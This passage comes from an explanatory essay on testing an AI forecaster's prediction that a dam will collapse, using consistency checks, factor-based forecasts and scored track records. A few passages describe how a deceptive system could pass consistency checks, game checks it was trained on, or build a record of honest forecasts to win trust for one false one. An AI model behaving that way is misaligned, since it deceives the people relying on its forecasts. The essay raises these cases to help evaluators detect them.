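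Even the best questions removed little of the uncertainty. The highest score was 6.3%, for whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. The best question from the public sites scored 0.28%. A question about whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money averaged 3.6%, but mostly because of one superforecaster, who would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

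On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, while a group of 11 worried experts put it at 17%. The two groups also seemed to value different evidence. The superforecasters responded most to concrete harm, while the experts also cared a great deal about whether researchers had managed to make advanced AI safe. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence, but a similar split could easily arise over the dam. Engineers who believe the forecast and those who doubt it should each say in advance which readings would change their minds.

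They should not guess each other's ratings of the questions. McCaslin and colleagues asked five people who knew the experts' views well to rank the questions as the experts would, and the rankings were a poor guide to the experts' own ratings. One question picked at random from the bottom half came second among the questions about 2030 when the experts rated them.

The study also offers a way to handle overlapping events. The researchers asked superforecasters for the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of four events, instead of multiplying the events' separate effects. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 10.7 times their current estimate if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did. Three readings at the dam have only eight combinations, so the engineers could estimate the chance of each one directly, both for a sound forecast and for a mistaken one. These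 estimates would then include the effect of shared rainfall.

All these scores measure what forecasters say would change their minds. The first questions are not due until 2030, so nobody knows yet whether the forecasters will change their estimates as they said, or whether the events they chose are good signs of what is coming. The engineers have better evidence, because they can look up how the same instruments behaved at dams that later failed.

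### Building a forecast from separate factors

The engineers can also ask the system to show how much each piece of evidence contributed to its 60%. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting system that does this, AuditForecast, which they describe in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. They observe that AI forecasters usually gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a probability without calculating it from the evidence. In AuditForecast, the AI first works out a base probability, using a standard mathematical model if one suits the question. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out, gives each one a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the base odds by these ratios.

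In one example, the system estimated the chance that Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The price was $296.71, and a standard model of daily price movements gave a 23.6% chance, or odds of 0.308. The system reduced the odds for weak stock futures (× 0.85) and for the share's repeated failure to stay above $300 (× 0.78), then increased them for good company results (× 1.12). The final odds were 0.229, a probability of 19%. The share did not close above $300. Three research agents that wrote long prose reports had given 75%, 45% and 43%, but a single example chosen by the system's developers proves little.

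The broader results are more useful. Using questions that resolved in April and May 2026, Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with the same AI model searching and reasoning freely, and with the probabilities implied by prices on two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. These are the Brier scores for GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, where lower is better.

| Source of questions | Number of questions | Free reasoning | Market price | AuditForecast |
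|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| FutureX, a set of test questions | 49 | 0.1274 | None | 0.0922 |

AuditForecast also improved the results of two weaker models, but neither beat the market on Kalshi. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast scored 0.2517, no better than answering 50% every time.

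The forecasts were fairly stable. When Cao and colleagues ran the whole process five times on each of 50 questions, GPT-5.4's answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. When the same factor came up in several runs under different names, the runs agreed 86% of the time on whether it made the event more or less likely. This stability is only partly reassuring, because a system can make the same mistake in every run.

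Because the factors were written out, the researchers could check them for specific mistakes. They had an AI judge compare the factors in forecasts of share prices with what happened afterwards. It rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, and the errors in size were mostly overstatements. Forecasts could also count the same cause twice, as with the rainfall at the dam. AuditForecast normally includes an instruction to merge factors that share a cause. In the cases where this made a difference, removing the instruction raised the average number of factors from 1.1 to 2.6 and worsened the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.104.

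All the questions in the main tests resolved within a week, and many were about share prices, which have good data and standard models. An 18-month forecast about one dam has neither advantage. Still, the format would help the engineers see where the 60% comes from.

Suppose the system starts from the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. In the invented records of old dams, 10% would have collapsed if their owners had left them alone. If that figure covers a similar period, the starting odds are 0.111. The system then multiplies the odds by 3 for the pressure under the base, by 3 for the crack and by 1.5 for poor concrete. The odds become 1.5, a probability of 60%. The engineers can say whether the pressure and the crack are separate pieces of evidence, even though they may have no opinion about the 60%. If the pressure opened the crack, the system should drop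 one of the 3s, and the risk falls to 33%.

The starting probability needs as much scrutiny as the factors. When Cao and colleagues simply told a model to list its evidence and weight each item, it almost always started from 50% without giving a reason. The calculation with the three readings also starts from even odds, and it has the same problem unless the engineers have evidence, such as the system's past record, that about half of its forecasts of this kind are sound.

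### The earthquake that did not come

By June 1978, Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, was predicting an earthquake of about magnitude 9.2 off the coast of Peru in late 1981, according to *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010). It would have been one of the largest ever recorded. Brady had studied rock bursts, which are violent fractures in deep mines, and believed that earthquakes develop in the same way. William Spence of the US Geological Survey supported him. Susan Hough works for the Geological Survey, many of whose scientists rejected the prediction, but she draws on the transcript of the official hearing and on letters and memos from the time.

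The experts had much the same difficulty as the dam's engineers. After a meeting in 1979, an official at the US government's disaster-assistance office reported that several of the Survey's scientists had admitted they could not understand the theory. The official still found it compelling and kept promoting it for two years.

In January 1981, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of scientists set up to review such predictions, questioned Brady for two days. On the first day, the chairman interrupted him because nobody could follow him. On the second, the members kept asking for equations until he gave them a simple one in which larger earthquakes had longer warning periods. But Brady had said that the warning signs of a Californian earthquake in 1971 lasted about eight years, while those for the far larger one he predicted off Peru had begun only seven years earlier.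 The members could see this contradiction without understanding the theory. They concluded that neither the data nor the theory supported the times, places and magnitudes he had predicted.

The verdict did not calm people in Peru, but the prediction included smaller earthquakes that were due first. Brady had expected foreshocks above magnitude 4.5 near Lima in the autumn of 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* (March 1981). They did not come, but he took some minor tremors as a sign that activity was increasing. He would reportedly withdraw the prediction if no significant pattern of foreshocks appeared by May.

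By April Brady was predicting a foreshock of magnitude 8.2 to 8.4 on 28 June, with the main earthquake to follow. Spence disavowed the prediction in June, after a predicted foreshock failed to occur. No such earthquake happened on 28 June, but by then Brady had moved the date to 10 July. He reportedly began drafting a retraction on 9 July and sent it on 20 July. The Christian Science Monitor's *The perils of predicting earthquakes*, from September 1981, also dates his withdrawal to 20 July. It gives 10 August and 15 September as his predicted dates for the two main earthquakes. Hough's account gives different dates, at least partly because Brady kept changing them.

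John Filson, a senior official at the Survey, had flown to Lima to reassure the public. He found property values had fallen sharply, and his hotel told him bookings were at about a third of normal. Olson and Olson (2001), in *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, found that anxiety was widespread but that people changed their behaviour relatively little. In his report, Filson complained that the predicted date had moved at least three times since May. He wrote that if Brady could keep moving it, "he will eventually get a hit", and many people would then accept the theory.

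The missing foreshocks did more to end the affair than the council's verdict, since both men withdrew only after predicted earthquakes had failed to happen. But the missing foreshocks could have ended it months earlier. Brady would have found it harder to count minor tremors in his favour if he had agreed in advance what an absence of foreshocks in autumn 1980 would mean. The foreshock he predicted for 28 June was also too late to be of much use as a test. It would have been larger than the magnitude 8.1 earthquake that killed 78 people in the same region in 1974, so the disaster would already have begun by the time the foreshock confirmed the theory.

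### When correct readings mean little

Some predictions come true whether or not the theory behind them is right. LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists*, a textbook chapter, observes that most self-described earthquake predictors claim success if an earthquake of any magnitude strikes the region they named. Spence's standard was slightly stricter but still loose. In June 1979 Brady had written of a coming earthquake of about magnitude 7 near California's Salton Sea. That October, one of magnitude 6.4 struck about 50 km to the south, and Spence described the forecast as apparently successful. A magnitude 7 earthquake releases roughly eight times as much energy as one of magnitude 6.4, so under a rule written beforehand, this might well have counted as a miss.

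An increase in seepage at the dam during the spring rains would be one of these easy tests. The engineers can find such tests by applying each rule to past years. If the predicted increase occurred in nine of the last ten springs, seeing it again would add little support for the forecast.

Choosing which readings to count can also favour the forecast, even if each reading looks demanding. Suppose the system makes 20 predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true if the forecast is mistaken, and its supporters later point to three that did. If the predictions are independent, at least three would come true more than 99.9% of the time even with a mistaken forecast. The engineers therefore have to fix the list in advance and count every miss. They could also have the system give probabilities for a long list of readings, then randomly draw the ones to use, so that it can't steer them towards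 the safest. These steps would not expose a system that predicts every gauge correctly and lies only about the collapse.

The most serious weakness in the dam example is the fourth row of the first table, which has no early reading. Suppose the system gets its 60% by multiplying an 80% chance that the dam will start to lean by a 75% chance that it will then break. An engineer might agree with the first number but think that a leaning dam breaks only 7.5% of the time, which makes the overall risk 6%. Both forecasts predict the same readings over the next two months, so those readings can't show which forecast is right.

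This possibility also weakens the earlier calculation. Suppose the engineers start from even odds but believe that a mistaken forecast has a 50% chance of being wrong only in its last step. In that case, each reading would still come true 90% of the time. Three correct and independent readings would then raise the chance that the forecast is sound to only 63%, instead of 85%. More readings of the same kind could not raise it above 67%.

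To do better, the engineers need evidence about the last step. They could look for other dams that leaned as far as this one and count how many broke. They can also test the system on existing facts that nobody has measured, for example by drilling samples from the base of the dam and having the system predict their strength before a laboratory tests them. If the forecast depends on some unknown regularity in how old concrete breaks, they could cut blocks from a demolished dam of the same age and have the system predict how much load each will bear. They would still need some reason to think that a whole dam fails the same way as a small block. Brady made a similar assumption when he reasoned from rock bursts in mines to earthquakes.

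## Testing whether the system's answers fit together

The engineers can look for contradictions in the system's answers on the first day, two months before they get the first instrument readings. Suppose the system gives the dam a 60% chance of collapsing within 18 months if nobody intervenes and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of still standing after 18 months. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. The engineers can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing how the system reached either.

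A consistency check tests whether the answers to logically related questions obey the rules of probability. The table gives six of these rules, where P(A) is the probability the system gives to event A.

| Check | What the engineers ask about | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A, and A not happening | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A, and the same event in other words (A′) | P(A) = P(A′) |
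| Consequence | A, and an event B that must happen if A does | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conjunction | A, B, and both together | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| Disjunction | A, B, and at least one of them | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) |
| Conditional | A, B if A happens, and both together | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

### Two contradictions about the dam

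Suppose the system instead puts the risk of collapse at 65% within 12 months and 60% within 18 months. Any collapse in the first 12 months is also a collapse in the first 18, so these answers fail the consequence check. The five-point gap might be random variation, which the engineers could test by asking each question several times and comparing the averages. Even if the gap persists, it makes little difference to the decision, because both numbers are high.

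A failed conditional check could matter much more. The system expects the dam to lean and then break. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that the dam will start to lean, a 50% chance that the dam will break if it leans, and a 60% chance that both will happen. The first two answers imply a 40% chance of both (0.8 × 0.5), so at least one of the three is wrong. If the 60% is wrong and the chance is really 40%, breaching the dam would cost $10 billion to prevent an average loss of $9 billion. This check also tests the last step towards collapse, which no early instrument reading can test.

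All the questions in a check have to make the same assumption about what the government does. The 60% risk for leaving the dam alone and the 10% risk for breaching it don't have to add up to any particular total, because they describe different choices. Some checks apply only to conditional forecasts, such as the rule that the overall risk must equal the average of the risks with and without an event, weighted by how likely the event is. In the invented records of 1,200 dams, the conditional risks of 15.5% for breached dams and 5.8% for the rest average out to 7.4%, which is the share of all the dams that collapsed. The true causal risks, 5% with a breach and 10% without, average out to 9.2%, so a system that gave perfect causal forecasts would fail this check.

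### Chess engines and early language models

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such checks on systems whose answers people cannot verify. It began with chess, where the best programs play far better than any human. Leela Chess Zero, one of these programs, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The rating should stay the same if the players swap positions or if someone rotates a board that has no pawns.

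The chess program Leela usually gave consistent ratings. Swapping the players' positions changed the rating by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of 400,000 positions, and rotating or reflecting boards without pawns did so in 0.6% of 200,000. But some of the failures were severe. In one game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

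Random testing also missed many failures. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they used an algorithm that kept altering positions to make the contradictions worse. The dam's engineers could have another AI search for questions that the system answers inconsistently, instead of relying on the few they think of themselves.

The language models of the time were much less consistent. When GPT-4 was asked for the probabilities of a future event and its opposite, the two added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of cases. Its answers to paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of these differences between paraphrases.

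The researchers then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation failures fell to 2.9%, but large paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%. The researchers treat this as a small piece of evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others.

### Turning a contradiction into a betting profit

It is hard to say whether a 20-point gap between paraphrases is worse than a 20-point error in a conditional check. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) puts all the checks on one scale by measuring how much a trader could be guaranteed to win by betting against the forecaster.

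Suppose the system has to buy bets at its stated probabilities. It gave 60% to each outcome, so it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the dam collapses and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the dam stands. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Making a certain profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage.

If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever and make an unlimited profit from even a tiny contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move as the trader bets. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns the trader ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss.

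For the dam, the trader does best by moving both prices from 60% to 50%. The trader loses 18.2 cents on the outcome that happens, since ln(0.5/0.6) is −0.182, and gains 22.3 cents on the other, since ln(0.5/0.4) is 0.223. The trader therefore makes 4.1 cents whether or not the dam collapses, and this guaranteed profit is the arbitrage measure.

If a system gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the profit is about 1 cent, and the researchers count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is 5.7 cents, because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, eleven times the 1% the system gave.

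### How closely consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues then tested whether forecasters with less consistent answers are less accurate. They compared about a dozen forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on two sets of questions with known outcomes. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average arbitrage profit and its Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

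| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the only correlation above 0.9 for any single check, even including the study's second measure, which compares each contradiction with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by repeated simulation. A longer conditional check, with three linked events, also did well, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.75. On negation, the easiest check to understand, more consistent forecasters were more accurate on one set of questions but less accurate on the other.

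One possible reason is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. The same answers fail the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Some of the relationship exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they could help the government choose between two systems, but they don't show that a system is more likely to be right about the dam if its answers about the dam are consistent.

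### When developers train for accuracy or correct for consistency

If consistency and accuracy always improved together, training a system to forecast better would make it more consistent on every check. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles. They rewarded accurate and well-calibrated answers, but not consistency directly. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, made better forecasts on new questions. The researchers also ran the consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, with these results.

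| Check | Arbitrage profit before training | After training | Change | Change on the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Disjunction | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| All ten checks combined | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

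The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match the 15% and 4% in its detailed results. The model became a better forecaster but got considerably worse at negation. Its score on the conditional check, which had tracked accuracy best in the earlier study, improved only slightly.

Improving consistency directly doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the prices that the arbitrage trader would set. After four rounds using the negation check, the trader's average profit on that check fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and failures on the conditional checks increased. Using the paraphrase check instead improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175.

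Correcting a contradiction can make an accurate answer worse. Suppose the engineers settle the contradiction between 65% within 12 months and 60% within 18 months by changing both to 62.5%. If the true risks are 50% and 60%, the second answer was already right and the correction has made it wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example about an election to argue that one can't tell from the numbers alone which answer to change. It suggests looking at the reasoning behind each answer.

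Yuan and colleagues' method starts with one question. An AI then writes related ones, such as its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and reasons in the group, which has about seven questions on average, and revises the probabilities. In training, they gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

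They tested their method on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138, and their measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. They also tried other methods, and versions of their own with one part removed. The table shows the changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Failures to add up to 100% | Failures of the consequence rule |
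|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Full method without the training penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method without the written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Change the numbers as little as possible to make them consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Tell GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

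Two methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Dropping the penalty for inconsistency from the full method did not measurably change its accuracy, since the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% is well within chance. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from rereading the reasons, and hardly any from comparing different questions. Yuan and colleagues improved accuracy and consistency together, but their results give little reason to think that the greater consistency caused the greater accuracy.

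The engineers should therefore ask the developers whether they trained the system to be consistent or adjusted its answers afterwards to make them consistent. If so, its consistency is weaker evidence of its accuracy than the correlations from 2025 would suggest. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on these checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better, and suggest having an adversary choose the checks that the model is most likely to fail. The engineers could also ask for the unadjusted answers, each from a fresh conversation, so that the system can't match its earlier numbers. When they find a contradiction, they will probably learn more by comparing the reasons for the two answers than by averaging the answers.

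### Why passing proves so little

A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong only if the questions are related in the way the engineers think. "Will the dam collapse?" and "Will the dam still be standing?" are not opposites if a deliberately breached dam would count as neither collapsed nor standing. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast that influences its own outcome can cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank run, 10% and 90% were both honest predictions, so two copies of the same AI could give different answers without either being mistaken.

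Passing shows much less than failing, because very different forecasts can satisfy the same rules. The earlier forecasts of 60% and 6% differ only in how often a leaning dam is assumed to break. Both pass the conditional check, but at least one is badly wrong about the dam.

A misleading system can also pass these checks. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could help expose lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption seems reasonable for a system that invents each false answer separately. But a capable system whose real estimate of the risk is 5% could answer every question as if the base of the dam were much weaker than it believes. Its answers would fit together as well as honest ones, and more questions of the same kind would not expose it. The engineers would do better to drill into the base and compare its strength with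 what the system told them.

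## Scoring the system's past forecasts

Answers about the dam can be consistent and still wrong, so the engineers also need to compare the system's earlier forecasts with what happened. They should ask for all of its resolved forecasts, with proof of when it made each one, because a developer who chooses the examples can make almost any system look good.

### Two ways to score a forecast

For a single forecast, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. The engineers can average either score over a record of forecasts.

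The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. Suppose a dam collapses after one system gave it a 1% chance of collapsing and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The difference between the forecasts matters because, if a collapse would cost $30 billion, a 1% risk justifies spending up to $300 million to prevent it, while a 0.01% risk justifies only $3 million.

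An average Brier score can also hide how well a system predicts rare events. If 1% of dams collapse, a system that gives every dam a 0% chance of collapse scores 0.01, which looks much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which half the events have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but always says 50% for the others, and scores 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but does better than chance on the others, and gets a better score of about 0.1. The engineers can avoid this problem by scoring rare events separately and comparing the system with a forecaster who always gives the base rate for those events.

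### How a calibrated system can be useless

A forecaster who always states the base rate will also be well calibrated. In this invented example, two systems forecast whether each of ten dams will collapse, and two of the dams do.

| Dams | What happened | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Collapsed | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | Stood | 20% | 60% |
| 4 to 10 | Stood | 20% | 10% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.075 |
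| Average logarithmic score | | −0.50 | −0.27 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, because it gave each of the ten dams a 20% chance of collapse and two collapsed. But it doesn't help their owner decide which ones to repair. System B's calibration is slightly off, because two of the three dams it put at 60% collapsed and none of the seven it put at 10% did. Yet an owner who repaired only those three dams would have repaired both of the ones that failed.

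Paleka and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary papal election. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. One who gives five front-runners 10% each, and almost nothing to the rest, is less well calibrated if one of the five wins, but has told us much more. The engineers should therefore check both whether the system's percentages were right on average and whether events it rated likely happened much more often than those it rated unlikely.

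### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The best-known comparison of AI systems with top human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from templates, using data such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed conflicts. FRI calls these dataset questions. The other half are market questions, which come from public forecasting sites and prediction markets and often concern one-off events.

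The leading system came from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. FRI found no statistically significant gap between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or those from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These results don't prove that the systems match superforecasters, since a test can miss a real difference when the data are noisy. FRI says the results fit parity better than superiority.

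Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved.

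Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, criticized FRI's claim about a week later. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human results date from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that they do better in teams. They also answered different questions from the newer AI systems, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty. FRI acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

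Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about novel political crises, for which data are scarce. This seems the more important objection for the dam. Cassi's performance would be impressive even if it only matched superforecasters working alone in 2024, but the engineers need to know whether its skill extends to dams.

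### Copying the market's answer

A system can do well on market questions by copying the market's forecasts. ForecastBench normally gives forecasters the market price of each event, which implies a probability. Good Judgment quotes FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the exact price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used ForecastBench's published data to calculate what pure copying would score. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The results on market questions in August 2026 were as follows.

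| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| FRI's own basic AI models, without the market price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price (median) | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the market price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

FRI's basic models lack the tools that the leading systems use. Without the market price, they scored barely better than if they had answered 50% to every question, and when given the price, they scored worse than if they had copied it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the market price would have. The superforecasters also had the price, so part of their score may come from the market.

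Dominus then tested 527 entries individually against the market. After allowing for the few that will look good by luck, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was clearly better. The test slightly favored the market, because it used prices from ten days after the ones the forecasters saw. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each would count as significantly better if it were the only entry tested (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two alone because other people had already singled them out. But FRI had singled out Cassi for its high score on this same benchmark, so Cassi's result could still be partly luck.

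Two good forecasters should often agree, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the system copied it. But there is no market price for the dam's collapse, so if the system could see market prices when it made its past forecasts, the engineers should ask how well it does without them. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring systems on how much they improve on the human crowd, which would give no credit for copying. Trading profits are useful evidence for the same reason, since a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to bet. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's AI made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026 by betting where its forecasts differed from market prices. That is encouraging, but it covers only one company over a few months.

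### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters who have strong records on the site by giving both groups the same questions. In its report on the spring 2026 season, Metaculus says that it hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, which prevented the systems from copying them. It then combined the forecasts of the ten best AI systems into one team forecast and did the same for the professionals.

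*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in six seasons. Zero would mean that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
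| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was tiny (p = 0.935). But the spring season's 99 shared questions were too few to show which side is better. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest lead. The professionals also did better as individuals than the team scores suggest. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

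The spring results may exaggerate how well the bots would predict whether the dam will collapse. The bots beat the professionals on questions that asked for a number, scoring 3.47, but scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions like this one. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples.

AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. As of the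 end of 2026, the best AI systems are probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months.

### Why a good record may not carry over to the dam

The dam forecast covers 18 months, much longer than most of the forecasts in these records. Metaculus Cup forecasts reach about four months ahead. Some ForecastBench questions run for up to ten years, but most of its resolved questions are short. Accuracy tends to fall as forecasts reach further ahead. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters did as well on events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters did on events 60 days away. We don't know whether AI systems that match good forecasters at four months would still match them at 18.

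Evidence about much longer forecasts is scarce because researchers rarely want to wait decades for a result. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and others have studied forecasts that people made 25 years ahead. Astral Codex Ten calls this research the lone bright spot in the area, but points out that even if its results are reliable and generalize, they concern people, not AI.

Large dams also rarely collapse, so even a long record may contain few similar cases. Suppose the system has made 5,000 forecasts, and only three were about whether a large structure would fail. Good results on the other 4,997 would show general skill, but they might be weak evidence of how well it forecasts dam failures. ForecastBench covers topics very unevenly. In a breakdown of 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts, and only 98 were about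 the environment or energy.

A forecaster who does well on most subjects can still make the same mistake repeatedly on one. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. One possible reason is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust slightly, which works badly when a field is changing fast.

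The pattern may extend beyond AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The combined forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

In the dam example, the system gives this dam a 60% chance of collapse, although only 10% of the old dams in the invented records would have collapsed if left alone. The engineers should therefore look for earlier cases in which it gave a high probability to something that seldom happens. If only 3 of 12 such events occurred, the system has probably been raising too many alarms, even if its overall calibration is excellent. They should also look for its forecasts about the effects of actions, which models have been worse at predicting. Even a long,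 accurate record on closely related questions would not rule out that a system had been honest in order to win trust for one false forecast.

### How many past forecasts are enough

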